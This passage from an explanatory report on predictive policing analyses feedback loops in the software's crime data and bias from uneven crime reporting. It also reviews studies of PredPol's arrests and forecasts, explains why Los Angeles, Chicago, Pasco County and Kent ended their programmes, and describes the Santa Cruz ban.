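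Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of days in A and 11 percent of days in B. The patrols all end up in B, whatever the starting numbers, although a split in proportion to crime would be about 48 percent in A and 52 percent in B. As B's share grows, the officer goes there more often and finds more crime there, and nothing shifts the share back towards A.

That outcome can take a very long time. With these rates, the number of records for B grows roughly as the 1.1th power of the number for A. If both start with 100 records, B has about 1,260 by the time A has 1,000. That is only 56 percent of the total, and one officer would need more than 50 years to reach that point. When two districts have similar crime rates, a bad starting split of records does more harm than the runaway feedback.

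Patrols concentrate in one neighbourhood faster when crime rates differ more and when the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues tested both with the Oakland data, giving each record a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. The neighbourhood with the most drug records had 609, and one they chose at random had 7. Estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high in the first neighbourhood, so dividing patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 61 percent of them there, but in the simulation its share rose to 100 percent.

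PredPol's rule concentrates patrols more than a random draw does, because the software flags the squares with the highest predicted rates. If the officer always went to the district with more records, A would get every patrol from the first day, B would stay at four records, and nobody would learn that the two districts had the same amount of crime.

Ensign and colleagues propose to fix the loop by counting discoveries less often where patrols are frequent. When the officer finds a crime, a second random draw decides whether to add a ball for it to the urn. The chance of adding the ball equals the *other* district's share of the balls, which is also that district's share of the patrols. The table shows the results of this rule in the example with equal crime rates.

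| Over 100 days | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Days on patrol | 60 | 40 |
| Crimes found | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of keeping each record | 40% | 60% |
| Records added, on average | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Both districts now add records at the same rate, so the urn moves towards an even split. If the officer instead finds crime on 11 percent of days in B, the 40 days there yield 4.4 crimes and 2.64 new records. The new records are then in the true ratio of 10 to 11, however the patrols are split.

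Survey researchers do something similar when they give less weight to groups they have sampled too heavily. A police force could use this method without the vendor's help, because it only filters the records before they go into the software. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data for PredPol's model this way, its forecasts fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio.

The correction assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts. If officers in A search more people per hour, they will find more offences there, and the correction will not remove the excess. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work when discovered and reported crimes do not reflect true crime rates.

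### Adding the crimes that residents report

The officer in the urn model learns nothing about a district without going there, but real police forces do, because residents call them. Suppose that A has a crime rate of a and B has a rate of b, and that residents report crimes in both districts every day. Let w be the weight of discovered crimes in the data, so that reported crimes have a weight of 1 − w. A's share of patrols, x, settles where it equals A's share of the new records:

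x = a(1 − w + wx) / [a(1 − w + wx) + b(1 − wx)]

If w is 0, the data contain only reports, and x is a/(a + b), the correct share. If w is 1, the data contain only discoveries, and all the patrols end up in the district with more crime, unless the rates are equal.

Suppose B has twice as much crime as A, so that its correct share of patrols is 67 percent. If discoveries and reports have equal weight, B gets 73 percent. This is a real distortion, but B's share stays well below 100 percent because reports keep arriving from A even when nobody patrols there.

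For most crimes, discoveries have much less weight than that. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims and witnesses accounted for about 80 percent of reported crimes and police on the scene for about 6 percent. If discoveries have a weight of 6 percent, B's share is 67.1 percent instead of 66.7, so the loop still exists but its effect is too small for a police chief to notice.

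Ensign and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion. When they added reports to their simulation of PredPol, it still produced a runaway feedback loop. They note that the loop does least harm where districts have similar crime rates, which is also where a forecast is least useful. But their urn simulations used estimates of drug use as the crime rates and gave discoveries and reports equal weight, which is far too much weight on discoveries for burglary.

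Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) repeats a common criticism, that algorithms trained on police data predict policing patterns instead of crime. PredPol has responded to this criticism by saying that it does not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations to make its forecasts. Azavea, which created HunchLab, said that its models covered property and violent crimes and used victims' reports. The criticism is mostly right for drug offences, but a burglary victim who calls the police creates a record whether or not officers have patrolled the street that week.

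Still, policing affects how often people report crime. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which 10 percent more officers per head was associated with a 1.5 percent rise in the rate at which people reported household thefts. That would strengthen the loop slightly. Bad policing can reduce reporting. Another study Isaac cites estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police beat a man named Frank Jude. A model trained on calls would count that drop as a fall in crime.

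### When some victims report more than others

Victims' reports could mislead a forecast even if patrols never influenced the records. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this with a survey by the chamber of commerce in Bogotá, Colombia. The survey asked about 10,000 people in 19 districts whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. In the district of Usaquén, 18 percent had been victims, the highest share in the city, but only 13 percent of those victims had reported it, the lowest share. In Kennedy, 13 percent had been victims, and 28 percent of them had reported it.

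If each victim suffered one crime, as the simulation assumes, Kennedy had 1.6 times as much crime as Usaquén but 3.4 times as many crime reports.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crimes to match the survey, deleted those that victims would not have reported, and trained an aftershock model like PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked 50 one-kilometre-wide squares as hot spots. It flagged about 20 hot spots for every 100 that Usaquén really had, and 126 for every 100 in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims reported crimes, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to be flagged.

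Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate, to correct for unreported crime, gave many districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. The division raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor, so it cannot show which squares had the unreported crimes. Correcting individual squares would take a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas. The national crime survey in the United States publishes reporting rates only for the country and for broad urban, suburban and rural areas.

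Akpinar and colleagues also tried a simple moving average of past crimes, which was biased in the same way. The bias therefore comes from the crime reports, and a police force that dropped its software and went back to an ordinary hot spot map would still have it. This weakens the case for a ban on forecasting software alone but strengthens the case for checking whatever map a force uses.

In the United States, it is hard to predict which neighbourhoods gain or lose patrols because of differences in crime reporting. Some studies that Isaac cites found that non-white victims report less often than white victims. But Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender were reported most often, at 44 percent, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other pairings. Research cited in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*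 (2025) suggests that people's willingness to report crime depends more on whether they see the police as just and legitimate than on whether they think the police are effective. Low reporting could therefore leave the neighbourhoods that trust police least with too few patrols, while the feedback loop in drug records sends them too many.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a way to spot uneven reporting without a survey, by comparing each area's reports with those of similar areas and flagging outliers. A flagged area may simply have unusual crime, so the method can show an auditor where to look but cannot estimate how much crime goes unreported.

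### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) also tested for bias, using arrests from the Los Angeles field trial. A random draw each day decided whether officers patrolled boxes chosen by the algorithm or by an analyst, and the paper compared arrests on the two kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were directors of it at the time.

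The racial mix of arrests was nearly the same on analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 66 percent of arrests on analyst days and 67 percent on algorithm days. In Foothill, Latino people made up 69 percent on both. Total arrests were also similar, at 5,470 on analyst days and 5,325 on algorithm days, after adjusting for the unequal number of days in North Hollywood.

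Inside the boxes, though, police made 326 arrests where the algorithm chose the locations and 169 where analysts did. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. They found that arrests per recorded crime were about the same in both kinds of box in two divisions, and lower in the algorithm's boxes in Foothill.

That adjustment is a weak test for a feedback loop. An officer who stops someone and finds drugs adds both an arrest and a recorded crime, so if patrols led to more discoveries, both numbers could rise while the ratio of arrests to crimes stayed the same. The crime counts are also puzzling. The paper lists 1,937 crimes in the algorithm's boxes in Southwest over 117 days, or about 17 a day. Those boxes covered little more than 1 percent of the division, yet the whole division had only about 8 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles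 a day. The 1,937 includes other kinds of crime, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a number, and the paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

A better test was possible because the trial saved both sets of boxes every day. Researchers could have compared arrests in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers patrolled them with arrests in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had the analyst's map. That would have separated the effect of sending police from the effect of choosing a busier place. Brantingham and colleagues do not report this comparison.

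The evidence on the race of people arrested inside the boxes is also imprecise. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70 percent of arrests in the analyst's boxes (71 of 102) and 76 percent in the algorithm's (158 of 208). That difference could easily be chance, but the data are compatible with a share anywhere from 4 percentage points lower to 17 points higher in the algorithm's boxes.

Brantingham and colleagues compared two maps made from the same police records, one by an algorithm and one by an analyst. If both maps sent officers to streets that police already watched too closely, the arrests would have the same racial mix whichever map officers used, and would be biased either way. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the arrests were already biased. It also leaves out stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The Los Angeles police have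 about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and only about 1.6 percent are arrests.

The trial also could not show a feedback loop building up over time. Officers switched between the two maps from day to day, so the analyst could also use any records they created on algorithm days, and each division took part for less than eight months. The result supports only the narrower claim that replacing an analyst's map with PredPol's did not noticeably change who was arrested across a division. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to forecasts of reported property crime and say that pessimism may be warranted if police forecast arrests or discretionary offences.

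### Where PredPol's forecasts fell

The Markup (2021) and the technology site Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American cities and counties, from the same unsecured server that later supplied the Plainfield forecasts. They counted the forecasts in each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then compared the residents of the most and least targeted 5 percent of block groups with the population of the whole city or county.

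| Residents | Places, out of 38, where the most targeted areas had more than their usual share | Places where the least targeted areas did |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 | 6 |
| Latino | 21 | 7 |
| White | 8 | 28 |

In 27 of the 38 places, the most targeted areas also had a larger share than usual of households with incomes under $45,000. In Salisbury, Maryland, at least 26 percent of residents in the typical block group were Black, compared with at least 51 percent in the most targeted ones.

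Across all block groups, the relationship was weaker. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation between the number of forecasts and the Black share of residents was 0.16, and for the white share it was −0.26. Some of the pattern may not show up at this scale, because block groups are much larger than a forecast box. In 89 of the 135 block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census, forecasts clustered on the blocks with more Black and Latino residents.

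One block group of 1,810 residents in Jacksonville, Texas, received 12,187 forecasts of assault or vehicle burglary in nearly two years, about 19 a day. PredPol said the city had been using too many daily shifts, which produced extra forecasts.

None of this shows whether the forecasts exceeded the true crime rate. If robberies are more common in poor neighbourhoods, accurate forecasts would also concentrate there. The Markup argues that at best the algorithm reproduced existing policing, noting that police arrested Black people at a higher rate than any other group in 90 percent of the places it checked. But arrest rates can themselves reflect biased policing, the problem the analysis set out to investigate. The study does show who would have had more police on their streets if officers had followed the software.

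PredPol's founders already had reason to expect this pattern. According to The Markup, a 2018 study led by one of them estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The researchers found a change that reduced the gap but made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods", and that it had not given the study to its police customers.

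The chief executive's argument depends on the patrols preventing crime. If they do, cutting them would leave residents of heavily targeted areas less protected. Otherwise, those residents bear the burden of extra police attention without any added protection, and that burden can be serious. The Markup cites a 2019 study which found that Operation Impact, a programme that concentrated New York police in high-crime areas, lowered the school results of Black boys living there.

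### What happens to the records when police follow the boxes

A feedback loop can start only if patrols add crime records. The Markup filed more than 100 public records requests and got usable arrest records from 11 departments. In those places, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same on days with and without a forecast. That suggests there was no loop, at least through arrests, but it could also mean that officers ignored the forecasts. Almost none of the departments would say how they had responded to them. Police did patrol the forecast hot spots in a randomized trial in Pittsburgh that Akpinar and colleagues describe. They made only four arrests in about 20,000 patrols, and serious violent crime fell.

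Simulations cannot settle this question, because they have to assume how patrols change the records. In their 2026 simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues assumed that police presence has no effect on crime and that police records include every crime. They warn that in a longer simulation, the racial bias in the forecasts could even change direction.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes much closer to measuring a loop in the field. It studies an unnamed American city of more than a million people. Until November 2019, PredPol made the city's daytime boxes from records of assaults, robberies, car thefts, thefts from cars and calls about gunshots. Then the police added home and commercial burglaries, which changed the boxes that officers saw, but the software went on calculating the old boxes in the background. Jabri could therefore compare places in the old boxes that officers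 were told to patrol with places in the old boxes that they were not, after allowing for each place's past crime.

When officers had the boxes, there were about 3 fewer serious property and violent crimes for every 1,000 boxes per shift, against an average of 9.3. The data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from almost zero to nearly 6. There was no sign that crime had moved to the surrounding squares. This is better evidence for patrols than the trials in Shreveport and Los Angeles gave, but the comparison was with no special patrol, so it does not show that PredPol chose better places than an ordinary map would have.

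Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, more than the average of 0.5, so the size of the estimate is hard to take literally. The increase may have come from officers who heard shots, or from residents more willing to call when police were nearby. Traffic incidents rose by about 0.8 per 1,000 boxes, although that result was only marginally significant. One would expect those records to grow, since they depend most on an officer being present.

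In the boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not detectably among Black people. When Jabri included the surrounding squares, the gap between the two groups was statistically significant. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents also appeared to rise, with no clear change for white or Hispanic people. These results come from a working paper on one city, and Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went. But they are a reason for caution about the Los Angeles finding, because officers can treat people differently inside a box even if the forecast uses only reported crime.

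Patrols in Jabri's city removed more incidents from the software's input than they added, with about three fewer serious crimes and 0.6 more calls about gunshots, so a patrolled box would tend to drop down the ranking. This is the opposite of a runaway feedback loop, but it creates a different error, since the software may move officers away from a place where their patrols are working. Traffic incidents were not an input in that city. If the police had included them, every patrol that led to more traffic stops would have made the same box more likely to appear on the next map.

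## Why did police forces stop using these systems?

Police forces typically gave up predictive policing because a grant ran out, a budget shrank or a lawsuit became expensive. Most did not say that it had failed to reduce crime. In several places, inspectors or journalists had found serious faults, mainly in how the police ran the programmes. In one city, a list of violent offenders included people with no violent arrests, and the official patrol totals counted parked police cars.

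| System | When it ended | Reason the force gave | Evidence on crime it had by then | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER, Los Angeles | April 2019 | Inconsistent data | Studies of one pilot division in 2011–12 | A new "data-informed" programme |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | April 2020 | Budget cuts in the pandemic | The field trial of 2011–13 | The same new programme |
| Risk scores, Chicago | November 2019 | None in the inspector general's report | A study of the first of six versions | Police notifications to people chosen in other ways |
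| Prolific offender list, Pasco County | Announced in 2023 | Cost of a trial, given for the 2024 settlement | A fall in property crime, as in neighbouring areas | A list without scores |
| PredPol, Kent | March 2018 | A new model of policing | A test of accuracy and a four-month trial | A search for alternatives |

### The inspection in Los Angeles

Campaigners helped bring about the Los Angeles inspection. According to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*, the local Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published a critical report in May 2018 and asked the police commission's inspector general to investigate. The commission, a civilian board that oversees the department, ordered a review that August. The department stopped issuing its lists of "chronic offenders" that month, but the public did not find out until the following March, according to the Los Angeles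 Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

LASER had spread from one pilot division, Newton, to 16 of Los Angeles's 21 police areas by 2019, when the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General published its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*. The inspectors knew of no study of LASER's effects outside Newton or after 2012. A research company that had helped design LASER produced the Newton studies and received about $413,000 of the $900,000 that the department spent on LASER.

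The points system was supposed to determine who went on the list. The inspectors visited eight areas and found that two did not use points at all, five took informal suggestions from officers, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Two areas did nothing about the people they had listed, while another told patrol officers to try to contact theirs every day. The citywide database held 637 people, of whom 112 had a score of zero. Only 255 had a detailed breakdown of their points, and 44 percent of those had at most one arrest for violent crime.

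The inspector general found that most people on the list had little recorded contact with officers, though critics had feared they would face constant police attention. Almost 30 percent had no entries in the database after their names were added. When officers tried to check on someone's parole or probation, or otherwise make contact, they failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time. One complaint and one use of force appeared connected to the programme. But for about half of the entries, the inspectors could not tell whether LASER had prompted them, and the database would not include any stop that an officer did not record.

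The patrol figures were also unreliable. In 2018 the department counted 138,498 hours of police presence in LASER zones, where it concentrated patrols against gun crime. Empty parked cars accounted for 51 percent of those hours. The department argued that parked cars deter crime, but three police divisions had each drawn a zone around a police building, so cars in its car park added to the total. Violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones that year and 4 percent outside them. In six of the thirteen divisions the inspectors compared, the zones did no better than the surrounding streets.

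The department had two systems for measuring patrol time in PredPol's boxes, and their totals differed widely. In 2018 one recorded 3,877 hours in Devonshire and the other 901, while in Harbor the first recorded 9 hours and the second 373. The inspectors then examined January 2019 data from the location devices in police cars. They found 24,247 visits to boxes, 74 percent of which lasted less than a minute. Officers were mostly driving through or past the boxes, and the one with the most visits, 458, contained a police building.

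Officers spent far more time in the boxes during the field trial than they did later. The trial's results imply about 4,400 minutes of patrol per division per week, compared with about 830 in January 2019, or about 1,550 in 2018 according to the department's other system. If each minute had prevented as much crime as Mohler and colleagues estimated, which is doubtful, the later patrols would have reduced crime by between 1 and 3 percent. The comparison is rough because officers used to log their own time and could inflate it by forgetting to log out. Still, the trial's 7.4 percent reduction was never a reasonable forecast for the way the department used PredPol in 2019.

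### Why LASER ended a year before PredPol

The inspector general's recommendations included written rules for choosing people, a way for them to appeal, consistent patrol data and independent evaluations, but not closing either programme. At a commission meeting in April 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times, Chief Michel Moore argued that the programmes had brought the lowest crime rates in years. The next day, Moore and other leaders ended LASER. The department's spokesman said the data was "inconsistent", which matches the inspectors' main finding.

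The LAPD stopped using PredPol a year later. BuzzFeed News quotes a memo of 15 April 2020 in which the department blamed the pandemic and the city's financial crisis. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited the campaign instead. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes Moore citing projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", although the inspectors had recorded a year earlier that the company supplied the software free. The projection may have included a new charge, or staff and computing costs.

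Both explanations are probably partly right. The pandemic explains why the department had to save money, but not why it chose to cut PredPol. A chief who thought the software was preventing many car thefts would have had a strong reason to keep it. But PredPol had faced two years of public criticism, and inspectors had been unable to show a benefit, so it was easy to cut.

Some of the most important evidence about PredPol came too late to affect the decision. In January 2021, The Markup followed a link on the department's public website and downloaded the forecasts behind its study of race and income. The Plainfield accuracy check and Jabri's more favourable study of patrols came later still.

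In April 2020, the month it dropped PredPol, the department launched Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing. Its guidebook (LAPD, 2021) lists the main components as neighbourhood policing, location-based enforcement and a focus on victims. Architecture of Surveillance's *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing*, written by critics, describes the programme as many of the same elements as LASER under new names. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020) also objected to it. The guidebook supports the critics' point at least on location-based enforcement. In it, the LAPD also tells each area to use police data to judge whether its own actions changed crime, which the inspectors had been unable to do with such data.

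### Chicago's scores and the end of the grant

Chicago's list named 426 people in 2013. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The later versions scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, for any offence. The score was meant to show the risk of shooting someone or being shot, but gunshot victims with no arrest record had no score because the police had no identification number for victims.

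The end of federal funding explains the timing of Chicago's decision to close its programme better than the inspector general's findings, which R Street gives as the reason. The programme had depended on $3.8 million in federal grants, and the police department had no plan for continuing without them. The last grant period ended on 30 September 2019, and the department shut the programme down on 1 November. When it told the inspectors in August that it would do so, it did not have a copy of the algorithm, which the Illinois Institute of Technology had developed and run. The inspector general's advisory came out in January 2020, although the department may have known what the inspectors would find, since they had been questioning officials since at least April 2019.

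The inspectors called the scores unreliable, explaining that they meant unfit for everyday police use, not statistically inaccurate. The department had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who had stayed out of trouble since 2016 kept their old scores and people first arrested in 2017 had none. Some records listed crimes dated after the person's death.

Officers also misunderstood the scores. About 16 percent of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought about 95 percent were, and an intelligence officer said all of them were. The only training material for commanders described an older version of the model. Any officer could look up a score, and from March 2015 police wrote scores into arrest reports. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency could see the scores, but the county sheriff had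 access to them, and the police sometimes sent them to prosecutors.

The most serious finding was that an arrest could raise a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted them. A high score could lead to a "custom notification", in which police contacted people they thought were at risk and offered social services. Under police rules, people who had received one could face harsher charges the next time police arrested them. Someone could therefore be punished more severely because of an earlier, unproven accusation.

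The ACLU of Illinois welcomed the closure and referred to "a study showing [the databases] ineffective". Saunders and colleagues had studied only the first version, and their results were too imprecise to rule out a benefit. When RAND published that evaluation, the police announced that they were already using version 5. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5, so the police had no evidence about the effects of the scores they were using.

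Custom notifications continued after the scores ended, with names from other sources. The inspectors recommended that the department find out whether its officers' other ways of choosing people had any basis in evidence. They were right, because names chosen by officers can be as unreliable as those chosen by a formula and are harder to check.

### Home visits in Pasco County

In Pasco County, Florida, journalists and lawyers did most of the investigating. Chris Nocco became sheriff in 2011 and promised to stop crimes before they happened. *Targeted*, a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation, reconstructed his office's system from documents, dispatch logs and body-camera video. People received points for being a suspect and for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. Their scores could also rise if they appeared in five or more police reports, including as a witness or victim. Every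 three months a computer produced a pool of names, from which analysts picked about 100 "prolific offenders" by hand.

Deputies then went to their homes, making more than 12,500 checks from September 2015. In five years the programme covered almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18. One 15-year-old had at least 21 visits in about five months, although a juvenile probation officer was already supervising him. One former deputy summed up the instructions as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." A former corporal said that when families would not cooperate, deputies looked for minor violations and even measured the grass. An unpaid fine could lead to an arrest warrant.

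In the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, the sheriff's office denied harassing anyone. It argued that the scores ignored race and that seven complaints about code citations were few among 12,000 checks. The reporters replied that many of those checks were at the same homes, with about 200 addresses visited more than ten times each. Some of the former deputies were suing the office, so there is reason to treat their accounts with caution, but the lawsuit over the visits produced similar evidence from people still working there. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes a deputy's email: "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, which represented the families.

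The sheriff's office also credited the programme with a 35.6 percent fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019. The Tampa Bay Times found similar falls in the seven other largest police jurisdictions nearby. Violent crime per resident rose by 8 percent in the sheriff's jurisdiction but fell by at least 14 percent in each of the others. The sheriff's office replied that its neighbours also used intelligence-led policing, and that more people were reporting rape. Four of the neighbouring agencies told the newspaper that they did not use algorithms to pick priority offenders. These comparisons give no sign that the visits reduced crime, but the counties differ in too many ways to conclude that the visits increased violence.

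The office announced in spring 2023 that it would end the programme, according to FlaglerLive. A replacement used no scores but still allowed deputies to check on people labelled "focused offenders". In December 2024, the sheriff settled with the four plaintiffs for $105,000 and promised never to revive the old programme. According to Wilson, the sheriff accepted in the agreement that the checks at the plaintiffs' homes violated the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect family relationships, privacy at home and liberty.

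The sheriff's office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" and said that a court had found its written policies constitutional, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. That does not contradict the agreement, which concerns what deputies did at four families' homes. The settlement is strong evidence that the programme harmed people, but not evidence about whether the forecasts were accurate. Even if every person on the list had gone on to commit a burglary, deputies would have had no right to treat their families that way.

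### Kent's accurate forecasts

Kent Police had some of the best evidence that the forecasts were accurate, since PredPol's model had outperformed an analyst in two of the force's divisions. According to KentOnline, the force dropped the software, which cost £100,000 a year, after a review in March 2018. Superintendent John Phillips said the force had looked at alternatives because of a new policing model centred on victims and witnesses.

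The BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software* reports that Phillips thought PredPol was good at forecasting where crime would occur, but found it harder to show that police had used the forecasts to reduce crime. PredPol's chief executive called Kent "a customer on pause". The force had adopted the software across the county after a four-month trial in late 2012, when street violence fell by 6 percent, according to Times Local News' *Police drop computer programme that showed where to send patrols*. Even if nothing else had changed, a fall that small would be hard to distinguish from chance unless there were roughly 2,000 incidents in each period compared.

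Phillips's explanation matches the research evidence more closely than any other official one. The forecasts predicted crime better than the analyst had, but nobody could show that patrolling the forecast areas prevented any.

### How much a withdrawal proves

A withdrawal is weak evidence that a system did not work, because police forces also drop systems that work. Suppose that within ten years police abandon 80 percent of systems that have no effect on crime and 60 percent of those that reduce it by a few percent. These figures are invented, but a gap of about that size seems plausible, because a police chief can't detect such a small reduction from the crime figures. If the two kinds of system were equally likely at the start, learning that a force had dropped one would raise the probability that it had no effect from 50 to 57 percent.

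Police forces' reasons for adopting the systems were not much better than their reasons for stopping. Federal grants paid for LASER and for Chicago's scores, and Los Angeles got PredPol free. If a programme starts because of a grant and stops when the grant ends, neither event is evidence about its effect on crime. A force's decision to keep its software isn't evidence that it works either.

A withdrawal suggests that nobody in charge saw a benefit large enough to defend. That is evidence against the more ambitious sales claims, but much weaker evidence against a modest effect that even the randomized trials were too small to detect.

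The inspections are more informative than the closures because they examined things that the trials had not measured. The trials in Shreveport and Philadelphia recorded whether officers carried out the patrols, but they mainly tested whether crime fell. They did not track what happened to information about individuals, since they tested forecasts of places. The study of Chicago's first list counted arrests and shootings among the people on it, but it could not show that later scores would reach prosecutors or that an arrest without a conviction could lead to harsher charges.

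Inspectors could find these problems because they had the files and could question staff. Their methods were much less suited to measuring effects on crime. The Los Angeles inspector general compared crime with patrol time and warned against drawing strong conclusions. The inspector general also repeated the 7.4 percent reduction from the PredPol trial and described it as twice the reduction from the analysts' boxes, without mentioning that the gap could easily be due to chance. Inspectors who rely on published research to judge effectiveness are likely to repeat its mistakes.

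### What continued under other names

SoundThinking took over the customers of Geolitica, PredPol's successor, but says it did not take over the prediction code. The older software's results, which were poor in Plainfield and better in Kent and Los Angeles, therefore do not show how well SoundThinking's forecasts work. R Street considers the added value of proprietary tools still unproven.

Some forces built their own models, including Avon and Somerset Police in England. Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* reports that the force disclosed more than 36,000 scores measuring how well its models performed. An independent analyst who reviewed them for *Wired* said that some appeared to show "genuinely poor predictive performance". The scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether acting on the better models helped anyone.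 The force's former chief constable, who now heads the College of Policing, the standards body for police in England and Wales, has urged forces to adopt effective AI quickly.

The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the US Border Patrol uses AI to search records from number-plate cameras for suspicious travel patterns, so that officers can stop the cars. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) summarises that report and lists similar stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. The system is closer to Chicago's scores than to PredPol's boxes because it flags individuals. Unlike both, it looks for crimes that may already be under way, such as smuggling.

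Some units also use financial data. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026), drawing on reporting by 404 Media, describes the Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. One team examined the finances of a man driving across Montana and saw patterns it associated with the drug trade. Local police then stopped him, citing an obstructed number plate, and charged him with driving under the influence. He learned of the team's role from a document the government had to hand over in his court case. The Border Patrol defended the practice to 404 Media.

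These accounts describe individual stops, many of which became public only because a driver asked questions or went to court, so they cannot show how often flagged drivers turn out to be smuggling anything. Measuring that would require a record of every flag and of what officers found, including the stops where they found nothing. The Montana case suggests that such a record may be hard to assemble even from inside the agency, because the reason local police gave for the stop did not mention the prediction. The inspectors in Los Angeles had the same difficulty with LASER, whose database often did not show whether the programme had led to a stop.

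## What do the existing bans forbid, and what evidence were they based on?

The bans differ most on place-based prediction, the use that researchers have tested in randomized trials. Two California cities forbid it. The European Union prohibits only some predictions about individuals, and its rules for "high-risk" AI also do not cover crime maps. Supporters of these laws mostly based their arguments on rights and discrimination, and trial results do not seem to have decided any of them. Nobody appears to have evaluated what a ban changed.

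### Santa Cruz and Oakland

The Santa Cruz city council voted on 23 June 2020 to ban predictive policing and facial recognition, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020), the ordinance stops the city from using data to predict where crimes may occur, so it covers the kind of forecast that PredPol sold. The council was due to return to the ordinance on 11 August for final adoption (Ibarra, *Santa Cruz becomes first U.S. city to approve ban on predictive policing*, 2020).

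A ban on predictive policing has to distinguish forecasting software from a map of last year's burglaries, because police can use either to choose tomorrow's patrols. A broad definition of prediction may also ban hot spot policing, which has a better record than the software, while a narrow one may let a force pick much the same patrol areas with a spreadsheet.

The Santa Cruz ban lets the city council allow the banned technology if it passes a resolution finding that the technology and its data meet "scientifically validated and peer-reviewed research" and that the technology protects everyone's civil rights. The Tenth Amendment Center (2020), which campaigns for limits on federal power, quotes the clause.

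The quoted wording does not specify whether the research has to show accurate forecasts, less crime, or less crime than an ordinary hot spot map would bring. The Los Angeles trial of PredPol's model, which reported 7.4 percent less crime, had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal five years earlier. A council that wanted the software back could have cited it. The civil rights condition would probably have been harder to meet.

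Santa Cruz could hardly have produced better evidence itself. It has about 65,000 people and probably records only a few hundred burglaries a year, while the hypothetical town with twenty neighbourhoods needed about 630 to have a good chance of detecting a 20% fall.

The police had already stopped using the software before the ban, so it did not end any patrols. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that they dropped it in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief. The Society for Computers and Law's *Californian city could be the first USA municipality to ban predictive policing* (2020) attributes the decision partly to a sense that the practice was no longer very effective. Mills supported the ban in 2020, telling the council that predictive policing put officers "in conflict with communities". He asked for it to last until the technology was "peer reviewed and scientifically proven".

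The campaign for Santa Cruz's ban was mainly about race and surveillance. Oakland Privacy's *First Municipal Ban on Predictive Policing in Santa Cruz* reports that Mayor Justin Cummings introduced the ban after joining a panel on surveillance and facial recognition. The ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, argued that predictive policing software "has been proven to magnify existing racial disparities".

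"Proven" was too strong for the evidence on PredPol in 2020. Lum and Isaac had simulated drug crimes, which PredPol did not forecast, and the arrests in the Los Angeles trial could not show whether the claim was true. The Markup did not publish its analysis of where the forecasts fell until 2021.

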